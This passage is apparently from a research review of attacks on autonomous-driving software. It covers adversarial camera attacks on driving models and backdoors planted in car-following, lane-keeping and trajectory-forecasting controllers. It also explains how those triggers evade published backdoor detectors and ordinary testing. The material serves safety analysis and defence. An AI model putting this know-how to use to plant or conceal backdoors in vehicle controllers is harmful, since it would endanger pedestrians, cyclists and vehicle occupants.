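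With the pattern in view, the models recommended the unsafe action in 68% to 73% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without an attack across this and a highway scenario. The models' descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 21% to 48% of frames, down from 90% to 95%. The failures typically lasted six to eight consecutive frames, half a second apart, which is too long for a tracker to bridge. They were most common between 25 and 10 metres, and a car at 30 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop.

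A car that followed this advice would probably hit the pedestrian. However, Fernandez and colleagues scored the advice and did not measure collisions, and a real car might have a separate emergency brake that did not depend on it. They measured detection by keywords, so a model could have detected the pedestrian without mentioning her. One model, LeapVAD, still mentioned her in 48% of frames but gave unsafe advice in 68%, so it must have done both in at least 16%.

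Detection of a concrete barrier in the highway scenario fell by 33 to 41 points, less than the drop in pedestrian detection. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that larger objects are harder to hide. But the highway pattern was designed to change the model's steering advice, not to hide the barrier, so this comparison is also confounded.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, counted collisions while attacking two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1.1-kilometre route in CARLA with heavy traffic. Their attacks blurred the camera images, added coloured strips or inserted ghost objects, but did not alter the LiDAR data. They report total collisions for each drive but do not break them down by type of road user.

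Their scores show which collisions involved pedestrians, because each offence multiplies the score by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. In one drive, Interfuser had one collision, ran one red light and received a factor of 0.35, which is 0.5 × 0.7, so it hit a pedestrian. The same calculation gives five pedestrian collisions in 36 attacked drives, four by Interfuser and one by Transfuser. Neither system hit anyone in its single drive without an attack.

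| System | Attacked drives | All collisions | Collisions with pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 18 | 51 | 1 |
| Interfuser | 18 | 13 | 4 |

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller loss of performance to its extra safety controller. Interfuser had far fewer collisions overall but more with pedestrians, which may be chance with numbers this small. The rate of about one pedestrian collision in seven drives can't be compared with Jha and colleagues' 83%, because Sahu and colleagues' attacks weren't aimed at anyone. Their results show that corrupting camera images can lead an end-to-end system to hit a pedestrian even when its LiDAR works normally. Stronger attacks weren't always more dangerous, since Transfuser got stuck after about three metres under the most severe continuous interference and hit nothing.

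There is even less evidence about cyclists. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) shows a simulated car driving into a bicycle after an attack, although it behaved normally without one. This is a single illustrated case from a study of two end-to-end systems, UniAD and VAD, and does not show how often such collisions would happen.

**Attacks that hide vehicles.** In recent tests on vehicles, errors still affected braking in newer software, but not every time. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), false data shared between cars made a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the lane, and the attacked car braked late in four of ten runs. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) delayed LiDAR data in a simulated car running the full Autoware stack. In the worst case, the car missed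 an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that reasons in words before it acts. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, and the newer version was more resistant. A few attacked runs went better than the originals because the attack changed the path of a car that was already driving badly, and it happened to avoid one accident.

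Detecting a person may protect her less in an end-to-end driving system than in a modular one. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) put two end-to-end systems, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, on course for a collision with another road user, without attacking any sensor. In about 96% of the collisions, the system had detected the other road user beforehand. DiffusionDrive was most reliable at detecting road users approaching from the side, yet it collided in half of those runs.

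*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* found something similar in a model that combines vision, language and driving. In 24 pairs of scenes reconstructed from real drives, adding an obstacle raised the frontal collision rate from about one in four to four in five. An attacker may therefore not need to hide a person from such a car to make it hit them.

Developers also find these systems hard to test. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked practitioners at one car company to rate twelve open questions about testing automated driving. The two highest scores, both 4.4 out of 5, went to questions about how to test end-to-end systems and how to show that the testing is complete. Only five people took part in the rating.

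Cars in simulations also hit pedestrians when there is no attack. In 7 of 20 simulator trials in *GuardAD* (2026), an experienced human driver hit a pedestrian who rushed into the lane. When the researchers tested DriveLM, a vision-language driving model, on recordings of the same scenario, it failed to stop in time in 13 of 20 trials.

Collision rates in simulation also depend on how the simulated pedestrian behaves. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compared CARLA's standard pedestrian with one modelled on human behaviour. The standard pedestrian was in a collision in 23.3% of runs and the human-like one in 7.5%, again without an attack. In Jha and colleagues' simulation, the pedestrian followed a preset route. A real person who noticed that the car wasn't slowing might stop or step back, so the crash rates in that study may be too high even for the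 software it tested.

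## Car-following controllers and planted triggers

Most of the attacks described so far corrupt what a car senses. An attacker can instead plant a backdoor in the speed controller, which makes the car misbehave even when its sensor data is accurate. Researchers have developed such attacks mainly against car-following controllers. An early example targeted a controller designed to prevent traffic jams.

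### How one car can smooth traffic

Traffic can jam without an accident or a bottleneck. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues in which drivers started evenly spaced on a circular track and tried to hold the same constant speed. Small variations soon grew into stop-and-go waves because drivers take time to react. A driver who notices late that the car ahead has slowed must brake harder than that car did, the next driver must brake harder still, and eventually a car farther back stops altogether.

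Stern and colleagues later removed such waves on a real track by controlling a single car. A controlled car can do this by slowing early and gently, so that the drivers behind it have less to react to. Stern and colleagues used a simple hand-written rule, which Wu and colleagues replaced with one learned in simulation by reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. At each step t it receives a description of the situation, the state x_t, and picks an action a_t. The simulator returns a score, the reward r_t, and the next state:

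(x_t, a_t) → (r_t, x_{t+1})

The rule that assigns an action to every state is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to earn the largest expected total

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where γ, a number no greater than 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. In the deep version of the method, a neural network represents the policy.

Wang and colleagues simulated a single-lane ring 230 metres long with 21 vehicles, one of them automated. That leaves 11 metres of road per vehicle, including the vehicle itself. The state the controller works from amounts to three numbers:

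x = (v, v_L, s)

where v is the car's own speed, v_L the speed of the vehicle ahead (the leader) and s the gap between them. The action is an acceleration or deceleration. The reward depends on the speeds of all the vehicles on the ring:

r = max(0, 1 − D/v_des) + max(0, 1 − C/C_max)

Here D is the typical difference between the vehicles' speeds and the desired speed v_des, C is their typical change in speed since the previous step, and C_max is the largest possible change. The reward reaches its maximum of 2 when every vehicle holds the desired speed.

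The researchers let waves form for 100 seconds before they switched the learned controller on. The controller removed the waves in about 50 seconds, after which the vehicles moved at about 14 km/h with gaps of roughly 5 metres.

### Two attacks on the ring

The attacker in this study tampers with the controller before the user receives it, and later drives the car directly ahead of the automated one. The attacker drives so as to create the combination of speeds and gap that serves as the trigger.

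In the congestion attack, the trigger made the automated car brake sharply when the clean controller would have accelerated gently. The car then sped up again. About 25 seconds later, the stop-and-go waves were back, and some vehicles came to a standstill.

In the "insurance" attack, the automated car accelerated into the car in front. The attack is named for its motive. In many countries the driver behind is always at fault in such a collision, so the attacker in front can claim compensation. Wang and colleagues ran the attack from 20 random starting arrangements, and the automated car hit the car in front every time. In the same situation, the clean controller braked at about 3 m/s² and avoided the collision, so the backdoor caused the crash.

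With 20 successes in 20 runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 83%. All 20 runs used the same simple ring, so they are weak evidence about other roads. The collisions were slow because traffic on the ring moves at cycling speed and the car in front was still moving. In the roles set out earlier, the attacker is in the car that gets hit, and the other people at risk are the automated car's occupants and the drivers behind.

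Wang and colleagues repeated the insurance attack on a two-lane ring with 21 vehicles in each lane, where the automated car also changes lanes to calm the traffic. The car again hit the vehicle ahead. Traffic in one lane stopped completely, and waves formed in the other.

Without the trigger, the tampered controller performed almost as well as the clean one. It earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean controller, a loss of 0.2%. The largest loss in any of the experiments was 1%. A buyer who compared the two in ordinary traffic would have no reason to suspect tampering.

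### Why ordinary readings can act as a trigger

A backdoor in an image classifier typically responds to something added to the scene, such as a sticker on a sign, which a person might notice and remove. The trigger on the ring is a specific combination of two speeds and a gap, each within its normal range.

The three numbers in the state define a point in a three-dimensional space. The controller assigns an acceleration to every point, and the backdoor changes that acceleration within one small region. A region that spans 5% of each number's range takes up 1/8,000 of the space. Some states are more common in traffic than others, but a test drive could easily last for hours without entering the region.

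Every reading is also accurate, since the leader really is at that distance and moving at that speed. Extra sensors therefore offer no protection, because a working camera, LiDAR and radar would all measure the same values that set off the backdoor.

The combination still has to be one that occurs in traffic, or it would stand out in the training data. Here Wang and colleagues rely on the physics of queues. In their simulation, a human driver who is a given distance behind another vehicle tends towards the speed

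v_eq = (d − d_min) / T

where d is the distance from front bumper to front bumper, d_min is that distance when the two vehicles touch, and T is the driver's reaction time. A driver going faster than v_eq slows down, and one going slower speeds up. On the smoothed ring, a clear gap of 5 metres at 3.8 metres per second corresponds to a T of about 1.3 seconds. Speeds and gaps in a queue therefore vary together, and a high speed with a tiny gap would look odd even if each value were common on its own.

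The researchers measured how unusual their triggers were with a statistic that accounts for this joint variation. The typical insurance trigger was only a third as far from the average as the boundary enclosing 99% of normal data, and the typical congestion trigger was a little over half as far.

They then tried two published detection methods on 80,000 normal samples and 800 trigger samples. Both look for a group of samples that the neural network processes differently from the rest. The first, spectral signatures, checks whether some samples stand apart along the direction in which the network's internal values vary most, but the trigger samples lay in the middle of the normal ones. The second, activation clustering, splits the internal values into two groups and scores how cleanly they separate. The score was 0.75 for the tampered data and 0.74 for normal data, so it gave no sign of a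 second group.

This failure is more worrying because both methods need access to the tampered training data, and a carmaker that received only the finished controller couldn't have run either. But both were designed for classifiers, and two failures don't prove that a backdoor is undetectable.

An attacker may not always be able to steer real traffic into the trigger region, because they set the leader's speed directly but influence the other two numbers only through the automated car's reactions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), largely the same group, treated this as a control theory problem in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*. They computed the set of states from which an attacker driving the lead car can reach the trigger within a given time. In simulation, nearly 100% of attempts that started inside that set succeeded.

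That figure applies only to favourable starting points. From outside the set, the attacker can't reach the trigger in the time available, however well they drive. Li and colleagues point out that developers could therefore train a controller to keep traffic in states from which known triggers are out of reach.

### Why the state leaves people out

Like other car-following controllers, the one on the ring has no input for a person. If someone stepped out between the automated car and its leader, the controller would choose the same acceleration as if the road were clear, whether or not it had a backdoor. For the same reason, an attacker can't plant a trigger in it that depends on a pedestrian.

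The reward also leaves out people. Its two terms are based on speeds and changes of speed, and stopping for a pedestrian would lower both. A controller trained on this reward alone would have no incentive to learn to stop for people.

The formula for v_eq also doesn't apply to pedestrians. It links a driver's speed to the distance from the vehicle ahead, but a pedestrian on a crosswalk doesn't adjust their pace to keep a steady gap. An attacker therefore can't use it to work out which pedestrian movements would look normal to the controller. A controller that avoids people would need different inputs, at least the pedestrian's direction of movement and position relative to the car's path.

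Cyclists are a partial exception, because a cyclist riding ahead in the same lane has a speed and a gap, just as a car does, and the state doesn't include what kind of road user the leader is. If a car's software passed a cyclist to this controller as the leader, she could in principle set off the backdoor by accident, since it responds to speeds and distances. This is less far-fetched on the ring than on a motorway, because the ring's traffic moves at about the speed of a bicycle. But Wang and colleagues simulated only motor vehicles, so there is no evidence of how likely it is.

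Similar omissions occur in related systems. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) planted a backdoor in a program that controls traffic lights, triggered by a particular way of driving. The program is designed to reduce the time that vehicles wait at a junction. It doesn't count the time that people wait to cross on foot, although a badly timed signal affects them directly.

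### Backdoors in classical controllers

Most cars keep their distance using much older methods than neural networks. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) showed that these methods can hide a planted trigger, although it was reasonable to think they were too simple to do so.

Earlier backdoors had targeted learned models. Burbano and colleagues cite the congestion study and a 2023 book chapter by members of the same group, *On the vulnerability of deep reinforcement learning to backdoor attacks in autonomous vehicles*, which they describe as a broader analysis of the safety risks. Their own targets were two standard designs. In the simpler one, a PID controller, the command depends on the error e, which is the difference between the actual and desired gap:

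acceleration = K_p·e + K_i·(sum of e over time) + K_d·(rate of change of e)

Three numbers, K_p, K_i and K_d, determine how the PID controller responds to its input. The other design, LQR, also uses the relative speed and the car's own acceleration. Neither controller receives information about people.

Engineers often tune these numbers using recorded drives, so an attacker who alters the recordings can shift the numbers. In *BADControl*, the trigger is a vehicle ahead that speeds up and slows down at a rhythm the attacker chose. The shifted numbers make the car overreact to that rhythm, much as a playground swing responds to well-timed pushes. At other rhythms, the car drives normally.

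Unlike the insurance attacker, this attacker stays out of the crash. The attacker drives in front of an innocent car whose ordinary cruise control copies the attacker's speed changes. The tampered car, following behind, responds to the copied changes by running into the innocent car.

Burbano and colleagues tested this in CARLA at 72 to 104 km/h:

| Controller | Attacker's speed changes | Crashes with backdoor | Crashes without |
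|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Gentler | 33% | 0% |
| PID | Harder | 100% | 0% |
| LQR | Gentler | 78% | 0% |
| LQR | Harder | 100% | 0% |

The last column shows that the same manoeuvre is harmless to a clean controller, which makes this stronger evidence than many of the perception studies offer. In the one crash described in detail, the two cars' speeds differed by about 19 km/h at impact. The attacker didn't need to drive precisely. Moderate random errors in the manoeuvre didn't change the number of crashes, and about 60% of the crashes still happened with larger errors.

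Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. The researchers ran Acero, a program that searches for manoeuvres that make automated cars crash, on each controller for more than 15 hours. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash with PID and none with LQR. At every step, Acero picks the action that brings the cars closest to a collision, whereas this attack has to let the gap grow before it shrinks.

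Burbano and colleagues also built the attack into a small robotic car that followed another at 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace. The robot crashed in half of the runs with the smallest speed changes and in all of the runs with larger ones. It never crashed without the backdoor. This is evidence that the mechanism works outside a simulator, though two robots in a laboratory are very different from two cars on a motorway. They also assumed that the car had no further safeguards, such as a program to detect abnormal behaviour. An independent emergency brake might have prevented some of the crashes.

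In these results, a crash means that the gap between the tampered car and another vehicle on the highway has fallen to zero, so a pedestrian couldn't appear in them. In a full driving stack, a low-level controller also carries out the planner's stops for pedestrians. A single stop lacks the trigger's rhythm, so it probably wouldn't activate the backdoor. But if the trigger had already made the car speed up and slow down repeatedly, the car might be accelerating when someone stepped out.

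A second attack in *BADControl* endangers people outside vehicles more directly. It targets the controller that keeps a car in its lane. This controller steers according to the car's position relative to the lane centre, and the LQR design also uses the car's angle. The trigger is a series of patches on the road that make the estimated lane position swing from side to side as the car passes.

The researchers set the disturbance at the level where a car without the backdoor just touched the lane marking. With the backdoor, the simulated car, which was 2.09 metres wide, crossed the marking by 62% of its width (about 1.3 metres) under PID control and by 43% (about 0.9 metres) under LQR control. The study treats the space beyond the line as another traffic lane, but on many streets it is a cycle lane or a verge where people walk. A car that strayed 1.3 metres into it could hit someone the controller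 cannot detect.

### Triggers made of several cars' movements

Later work has replaced the single-moment trigger used on the ring with driving behaviour that unfolds over time. In *Don't Watch Me* (2022), the attacker drives a normal-looking car nearby, and its movements activate the backdoor. The attack succeeded more than 98.5% of the time and changed normal performance by less than 3.1%.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, extended the idea to coordinated movements of two or more cars, such as two cars passing the automated car at the same time. They attacked driving programs trained on recorded drives in the MetaDrive simulator. When the trigger appeared, the automated car suddenly turned left or braked.

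The table shows how often a tampered car failed to reach its destination safely, first without the trigger and then with it. The planted action was a left turn, and each figure comes from 100 runs.

| Trigger | Easy routes | Medium routes | Hard routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass at once | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| One passes, one overtakes | 0% → 100% | 21% → 89% | 29% → 100% |
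| One brakes, one overtakes | 0% → 90% | 34% → 73% | 21% → 56% |

The trigger therefore added 35 to 100 percentage points to the failure rate. Its effect was smallest on the hardest routes when it required the most coordination. Clean cars also failed on 23% of medium and 18% of hard routes, so the driving systems were already flawed.

Complex triggers can be hard to keep hidden. In an early version of the attack, a single passing car set off a backdoor that was meant to require two, which would soon have exposed it in everyday traffic. Chen and colleagues had to make the backdoor more selective, but it still misfired in roughly one in ten near-miss situations on medium and hard routes.

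Unlike the ring controller, these driving programs can steer, so an attack could endanger pedestrians as well as the car ahead. Their state includes the car's heading and speed and LiDAR-based information about its surroundings, not just a queue of vehicles. The failure rates don't separate collisions from other failures or identify who was hit. But when Chen and colleagues tested one of the defences, the triggered car still turned left and ran into the roadside, where pedestrians would be on a city street.

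## Controllers that avoid people

The ring-road controller had no input for people, so a car on a city street needs another way to stop for them. Engineers use emergency braking, predictive control, rule-based safety distances and learned policies, and one car may combine several.

### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking relies on the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to reach an obstacle if neither changed speed:

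TTC = D / v_c

where D is the distance to the obstacle and v_c the speed at which the gap closes. For someone crossing ahead, v_c is the car's own speed v. The car can still stop if TTC is at least t + v/(2a), which is the earlier stopping-distance formula divided by v. At 50 km/h, with the same half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s², that comes to 1.66 seconds.

If the obstacle is a vehicle ahead in the same lane, the software needs little else. For a pedestrian, it must also predict whether she will be in the car's path when the car arrives. Suppose she is 2 metres to the side of that path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. If the car will arrive in 1.66 seconds, she will cover 2.3 metres by then, so the car should brake. If she then stops at the kerb, the braking was unnecessary. Deshmukh and colleagues note that such systems may give false alarms when they misjudge a person's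 intentions. This gives designers a reason to make the car brake as late as is safe.

### Predictive control

A predictive controller plans the next few seconds of driving, carries out the first fraction of a second and then plans again. Each plan solves a problem of this form:

minimise J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N, subject to P(d_k < d_safe) ≤ ε at every step k

Here J_k is the cost of step k, d_k the distance between the car and the person, d_safe the safety margin, and ε the highest acceptable probability that d_k falls below d_safe. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2023), the cost rises when a robot leaves its reference path, departs from its target speed or uses its controls harshly. The forecast for a pedestrian is a mixture of bell curves, which can represent several possible movements at once.

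The limit is above zero because a controller that allowed for every conceivable movement would hardly get anywhere. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) makes this argument for cars driving among human drivers. A limit of 1% at each of 20 steps allows a total risk of up to 20% over the plan. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) limits the total risk instead.

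The required gap depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If the error in the pedestrian's predicted sideways position follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a 1% limit requires an expected gap of d_safe + 2.33σ. With a safety margin d_safe of 0.5 metres, the gap is 1.2 metres when σ is 0.3 metres and 1.9 metres when σ is 0.6 metres. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes the same effect in a robot, which reacts earlier and keeps wider margins when uncertainty is high. An attacker could therefore bring the car closer to someone by making the forecast look more certain, without changing the predicted position.

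*Scenario-Based Motion Planning* acknowledges that the guarantee applies to the estimated probabilities, not the true ones. If an attack corrupts the forecast, the controller can drive at a person while its calculated risk stays within the limit. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) simplifies its forecasts by assuming that errors about different moving objects are independent, which is doubtful for a parent and child crossing hand in hand.

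### Safety distances set by rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), uses formulas to decide when a car is too close and must respond. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), it defines one distance along the lane and another across it. For a person standing in the road ahead, the distance along the lane works out as

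d = v·ρ + ½·a₊·ρ² + (v + a₊·ρ)² / (2b)

where ρ is the car's response time, a₊ the hardest it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards. With ρ = 0.5 s, a₊ = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs about 26 metres, slightly more than the 23 metres calculated earlier, because the formula allows for the car still accelerating when the danger appears.

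For pedestrians, RSS adjusts the distances and adds assumptions about movement. On a typical residential street, it assumes a limit on how quickly a pedestrian can change heading, and that in an emergency she will continue in a straight line after the response time. On some roads with a pavement, the car need not expect people on the pavement to run into the road. Right of way "is given not taken", so if a pedestrian steps out at a safe distance, the car must brake even if she should have waited. If she steps out closer than that and the car hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS.

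That last rule is about blame, and a car that follows every rule can still hit a child who runs into the road. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) criticises RSS because its main purpose is to exclude responsibility rather than to show that no unreasonable risk remains.

The engineering standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the minimum assumptions that safety models should make about other road users. In an overview, IEEE (2022), the professional body that publishes the standard, asks whether drivers really expect a pedestrian beside the road to suddenly jump in front of the car, or rely on what is reasonably foreseeable. IEEE (2024) reported plans to amend the standard to cover more scenarios and types of road user, and it now lists a 2025 amendment. It also publishes guidance on choosing and checking values for the assumptions. None of this covers attacks on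 sensors, since IEEE excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope.

### Learned policies

A learned policy may contain no explicit safety distance. If engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, how carefully it drives around people depends on the reward, which might be:

r = progress − c·collision

where "collision" is 1 if the car hits someone and 0 otherwise, and c is the penalty. Suppose that overtaking a cyclist gains 2 points of progress and a collision costs 1,000. The policy then scores higher by overtaking whenever the risk of a collision is below 1 in 500, a threshold that the designers may never have chosen deliberately.

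### How this differs from following a car

For car following, it is enough to know the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap to it, because that vehicle moves along one line. Describing a pedestrian's motion takes at least four numbers, for position and velocity in two directions. *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that pedestrians and cyclists may move more freely than vehicles and appear in unexpected places.

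Pedestrians can also change direction much faster than cars. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² takes 2.3 seconds to stop, while a walker can stop or turn within about a step. In the 1.66 seconds of the braking example, someone walking could move up to 2.3 metres in any direction, and someone running at 4 metres per second could move up to 6.6 metres. A car that allowed for pedestrians running into its path could hardly pass an occupied pavement at 50 km/h, so RSS assumes less than the worst case.

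Pedestrians don't signal their intentions with indicators and brake lights as drivers do, so an autonomous vehicle has to infer them. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) treats the intention to cross as a hidden probability and estimates it together with visible actions such as walking or standing. *PIP-Net* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) predicts crossing up to four seconds ahead in some traffic conditions. A pedestrian's position alone can mislead. For example, one of the dangerous situations that Deshmukh and colleagues collected involves a pedestrian who stands in the middle of the road to let the car pass.

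The vehicle ahead is usually in full view, but a pedestrian may be behind a van. If someone could step out 10 metres ahead, the car in the example must drive no faster than 30 km/h to stop in time. At 5 metres, the limit is 19 km/h. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions* reports that the RSS publications reject slowing for every possible hidden person as "over defensive, non natural driving".

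Class also matters more. The ring-road controller treats whatever is ahead as the leader, whereas RSS uses different limits for pedestrians and vehicles.

Finally, the car may be able to steer around a person instead of stopping. Moving 1.5 metres sideways at 4 m/s² takes about 0.87 seconds. Including the half-second delay, the car needs 19 metres to do this at 50 km/h, compared with 23 metres to brake, and 30 metres at 80 km/h, compared with 52. The steering distances leave out the room needed to straighten up again. Steering helps most at high speed, but it can take the car into a cycle lane or onto a pavement, so an error about one person can endanger another.

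### What a false value does to each controller

For each error, the table shows the dangerous case, in which the car fails to avoid a real person. The opposite error causes needless stops.

| Controller | False position | False speed | False class | False intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | The car brakes late or not at all | She seems to stay out of the path, or to clear it in time | The car may not brake, if the function covers only some classes | Little effect, unless the function uses a crossing forecast |
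| Predictive control | The car keeps its distance from the wrong spot | The forecast error grows with each step | The forecast assumes the wrong kind of movement | Crossing gets too little weight |
| Safety distances | The gap seems safe when it isn't | The required sideways distance is too short | The car applies the limits for another road user | Little effect, because the rules use limits on movement |
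| Learned policy | The action suits a different scene | The same, possibly with an abrupt change of action | Depends on whether class is an input | Depends on what the policy learned from posture and movement |

A small error in a pedestrian's estimated speed can cause a collision. In the earlier example of the woman 2 metres from the car's path, suppose an attack makes the tracker estimate her speed as 1.0 instead of 1.4 metres per second. The emergency braking system then predicts that she will be 34 centimetres short of the path when the car arrives, so it doesn't activate yet. Because her measured position is still correct, the system predicts a collision as she gets closer, but only after about 0.85 seconds. By then the car can't stop in time and hits her at about 43 km/h.

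False predictions of a pedestrian's intentions matter most in predictive control. *Real-Time Predictive Modeling and Robust Avoidance of Pedestrians with Uncertain, Changing Intentions* (2014) treats each action a pedestrian might take as a separate obstacle and allows a higher collision risk for less likely actions. If the overall risk limit is 1% and the forecast gives a pedestrian a 30% chance of crossing, the car must slow down until its chance of hitting her if she crosses is no more than about 3.3%. If an attack reduces the forecast to 0.5%, even a certain collision if she crosses counts as only a 0.5% risk, so the controller can keep its speed without exceeding the limit.

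### Attacks on forecasts of human movement

*Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues, 2021) describes the most detailed attack on pedestrian forecasts. The researchers tested six neural networks on recorded tracks of real people. Each network receives a person's last eight or nine positions and predicts the next twelve. The researchers shifted each of one pedestrian's past positions by up to 20 centimetres. The attack succeeded if the network then predicted that this pedestrian would come within 20 centimetres of someone else. People on foot rarely collide, so such a forecast is almost certainly wrong.

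The attack raised the share of forecasts containing a collision from 7–16%, depending on the network, to 59–90%, although the average shift was only 3 to 11 centimetres. Saadatnejad and colleagues point out that leading methods for locating people are off by more than 20 centimetres on average. But the pattern of the shifts matters more than their size, so ordinary measurement errors would seldom have the same effect. In one network, random shifts averaging 20 centimetres produced collisions in 18% of forecasts, while calculated shifts averaging 4 centimetres did so in 88%.

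An attacker may not need the exact network, because shifts calculated for one network produced collisions in 41% to 88% of another's forecasts. The shifts had almost no effect on an older, hand-written model in which people repel one another by rule. About 1% of its forecasts contained collisions, but such models predict less accurately. Smoothing the altered tracks reduced one network's collision rate from 88% to 62%, but the rate rose to 72% when the attack took the smoothing into account.

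These results come from testing forecasts without a car or planner. The predicted collisions were between two pedestrians, and the study didn't measure how often a false forecast would wrongly place someone outside a car's path. It is also unclear how an attacker would produce the shifts on a street. Someone would have to walk with an accuracy of a few centimetres, or interference would have to displace the person in the sensor data by exactly the right amounts.

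Later work on pedestrians has tried to guarantee how well a forecast resists such shifts. *TrajPAC* (2023) distinguishes between a forecast that stays accurate under attack and one that merely stays the same, which may have been wrong to begin with. In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) calculate a radius within which shifts can't change a smoothed forecast beyond a set bound. They found such a radius for every smoothed pedestrian forecast they tested, but the guarantee doesn't cover larger shifts.

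Most other attacks on forecasts involve only vehicles. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) increased the prediction error by about 150% with small changes to a vehicle's past track. *SA-Attack* (2024), which limited the changes to 1 metre, increased the average error by 120% and the error at the final position by 82%. A larger error isn't necessarily dangerous, because a false forecast that stays clear of the car's route has no effect on the car.

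*AdvDO* (2022) traced prediction errors through planning and control and found that they could lead to collisions. The attack most relevant to someone in the road is in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025), where another road user is on a collision course with the car but the car predicts that they will miss each other. The study's examples are vehicle manoeuvres such as left turns, and a pedestrian version would have to use movements that a person could realistically make.

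In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed ordinary objects near a parked car. These made an approaching automated car misjudge the parked car's position and heading, so it predicted that the parked car would pull out. On nuScenes recordings, they report a collision rate of up to 63%. The parked car never moved, so this rate counts conflicts with its falsely predicted path, not physical impacts. The planner responded with sudden braking, acceleration or lane changes, and the attack also worked on a real test car. This is good evidence that an error in perceived position can distort the forecast and change how a car drives. A pedestrian forecast could fail in the same way, but Lou and colleagues didn't test one.

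An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the forecasting program. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) altered as little as 5% of the vehicle data used to train such a program. A particular manoeuvre by one vehicle then changed the forecast for another, even when the manoeuvring vehicle was behind it and should have had no influence. Some triggers were easy to notice because they made ordinary forecasts worse. With 30% of the data altered, one braking trigger raised the average error on normal data from 3.5 metres to more than 5. The tests included no planner, so they don't show what the car would have done.

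Searches have found no published attack on a crossing-intention model, for pedestrians or cyclists, though one may exist. In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe earlier models of this kind as "not robust", but they were trying to improve ordinary performance, not to resist an attacker.

### Whether attacks on car following carry over

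The argument that they do has five premises:

1. Training can attach a harmful action to a small set of ordinary-looking readings without spoiling normal driving.
2. Controllers that avoid people also depend on data that an attacker could alter.
3. The attacker can produce the chosen readings on a real street.
4. Those readings look normal enough to escape notice before the car is on the road.
5. Nothing else in the car overrides the harmful action.

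If all five hold, a backdoor like the one on the ring road could make a car drive into a pedestrian.

The ring-road study and the later attack by Chen and colleagues support the first premise, and the training method doesn't require the other road user to be a vehicle. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor worked only because the network had overfitted its data. They added a common penalty on large network parameters, but the car still crashed.

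An attacker can poison the training data of a learned policy, or of predictive control when its forecasts come from a trained network. An emergency brake that uses the TTC formula, or a set of RSS distances, has only a few parameters. If engineers choose them from physics and test results, there is no training set to poison. Burbano and colleagues showed that even simple controllers become vulnerable when engineers tune them on recorded drives.

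A controller that avoids people has more inputs, such as posture, object class or a passing cyclist's path, which gives an attacker more ways to mislead it. The extra inputs don't necessarily make an attack harder. On the two-lane ring, the automated car's controller used information about the vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes, yet Wang and colleagues' trigger involved only one lane. The trigger readings may be harder to produce around people, because the attacker on the ring drove the leading car, while a pedestrian victim moves freely. The attacker would need an accomplice on foot or, as in Messaoud and colleagues' tests, a trigger that depends on a nearby vehicle.

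The ring-road method fits people worst on the fourth premise. Wang and colleagues' measure of how normal a trigger looks works only because a mixture of two plausible gap-and-speed pairs in a queue is also plausible. This doesn't hold for pedestrians, because averaging the positions of one on the left pavement and one on the right puts someone in the middle of the road.

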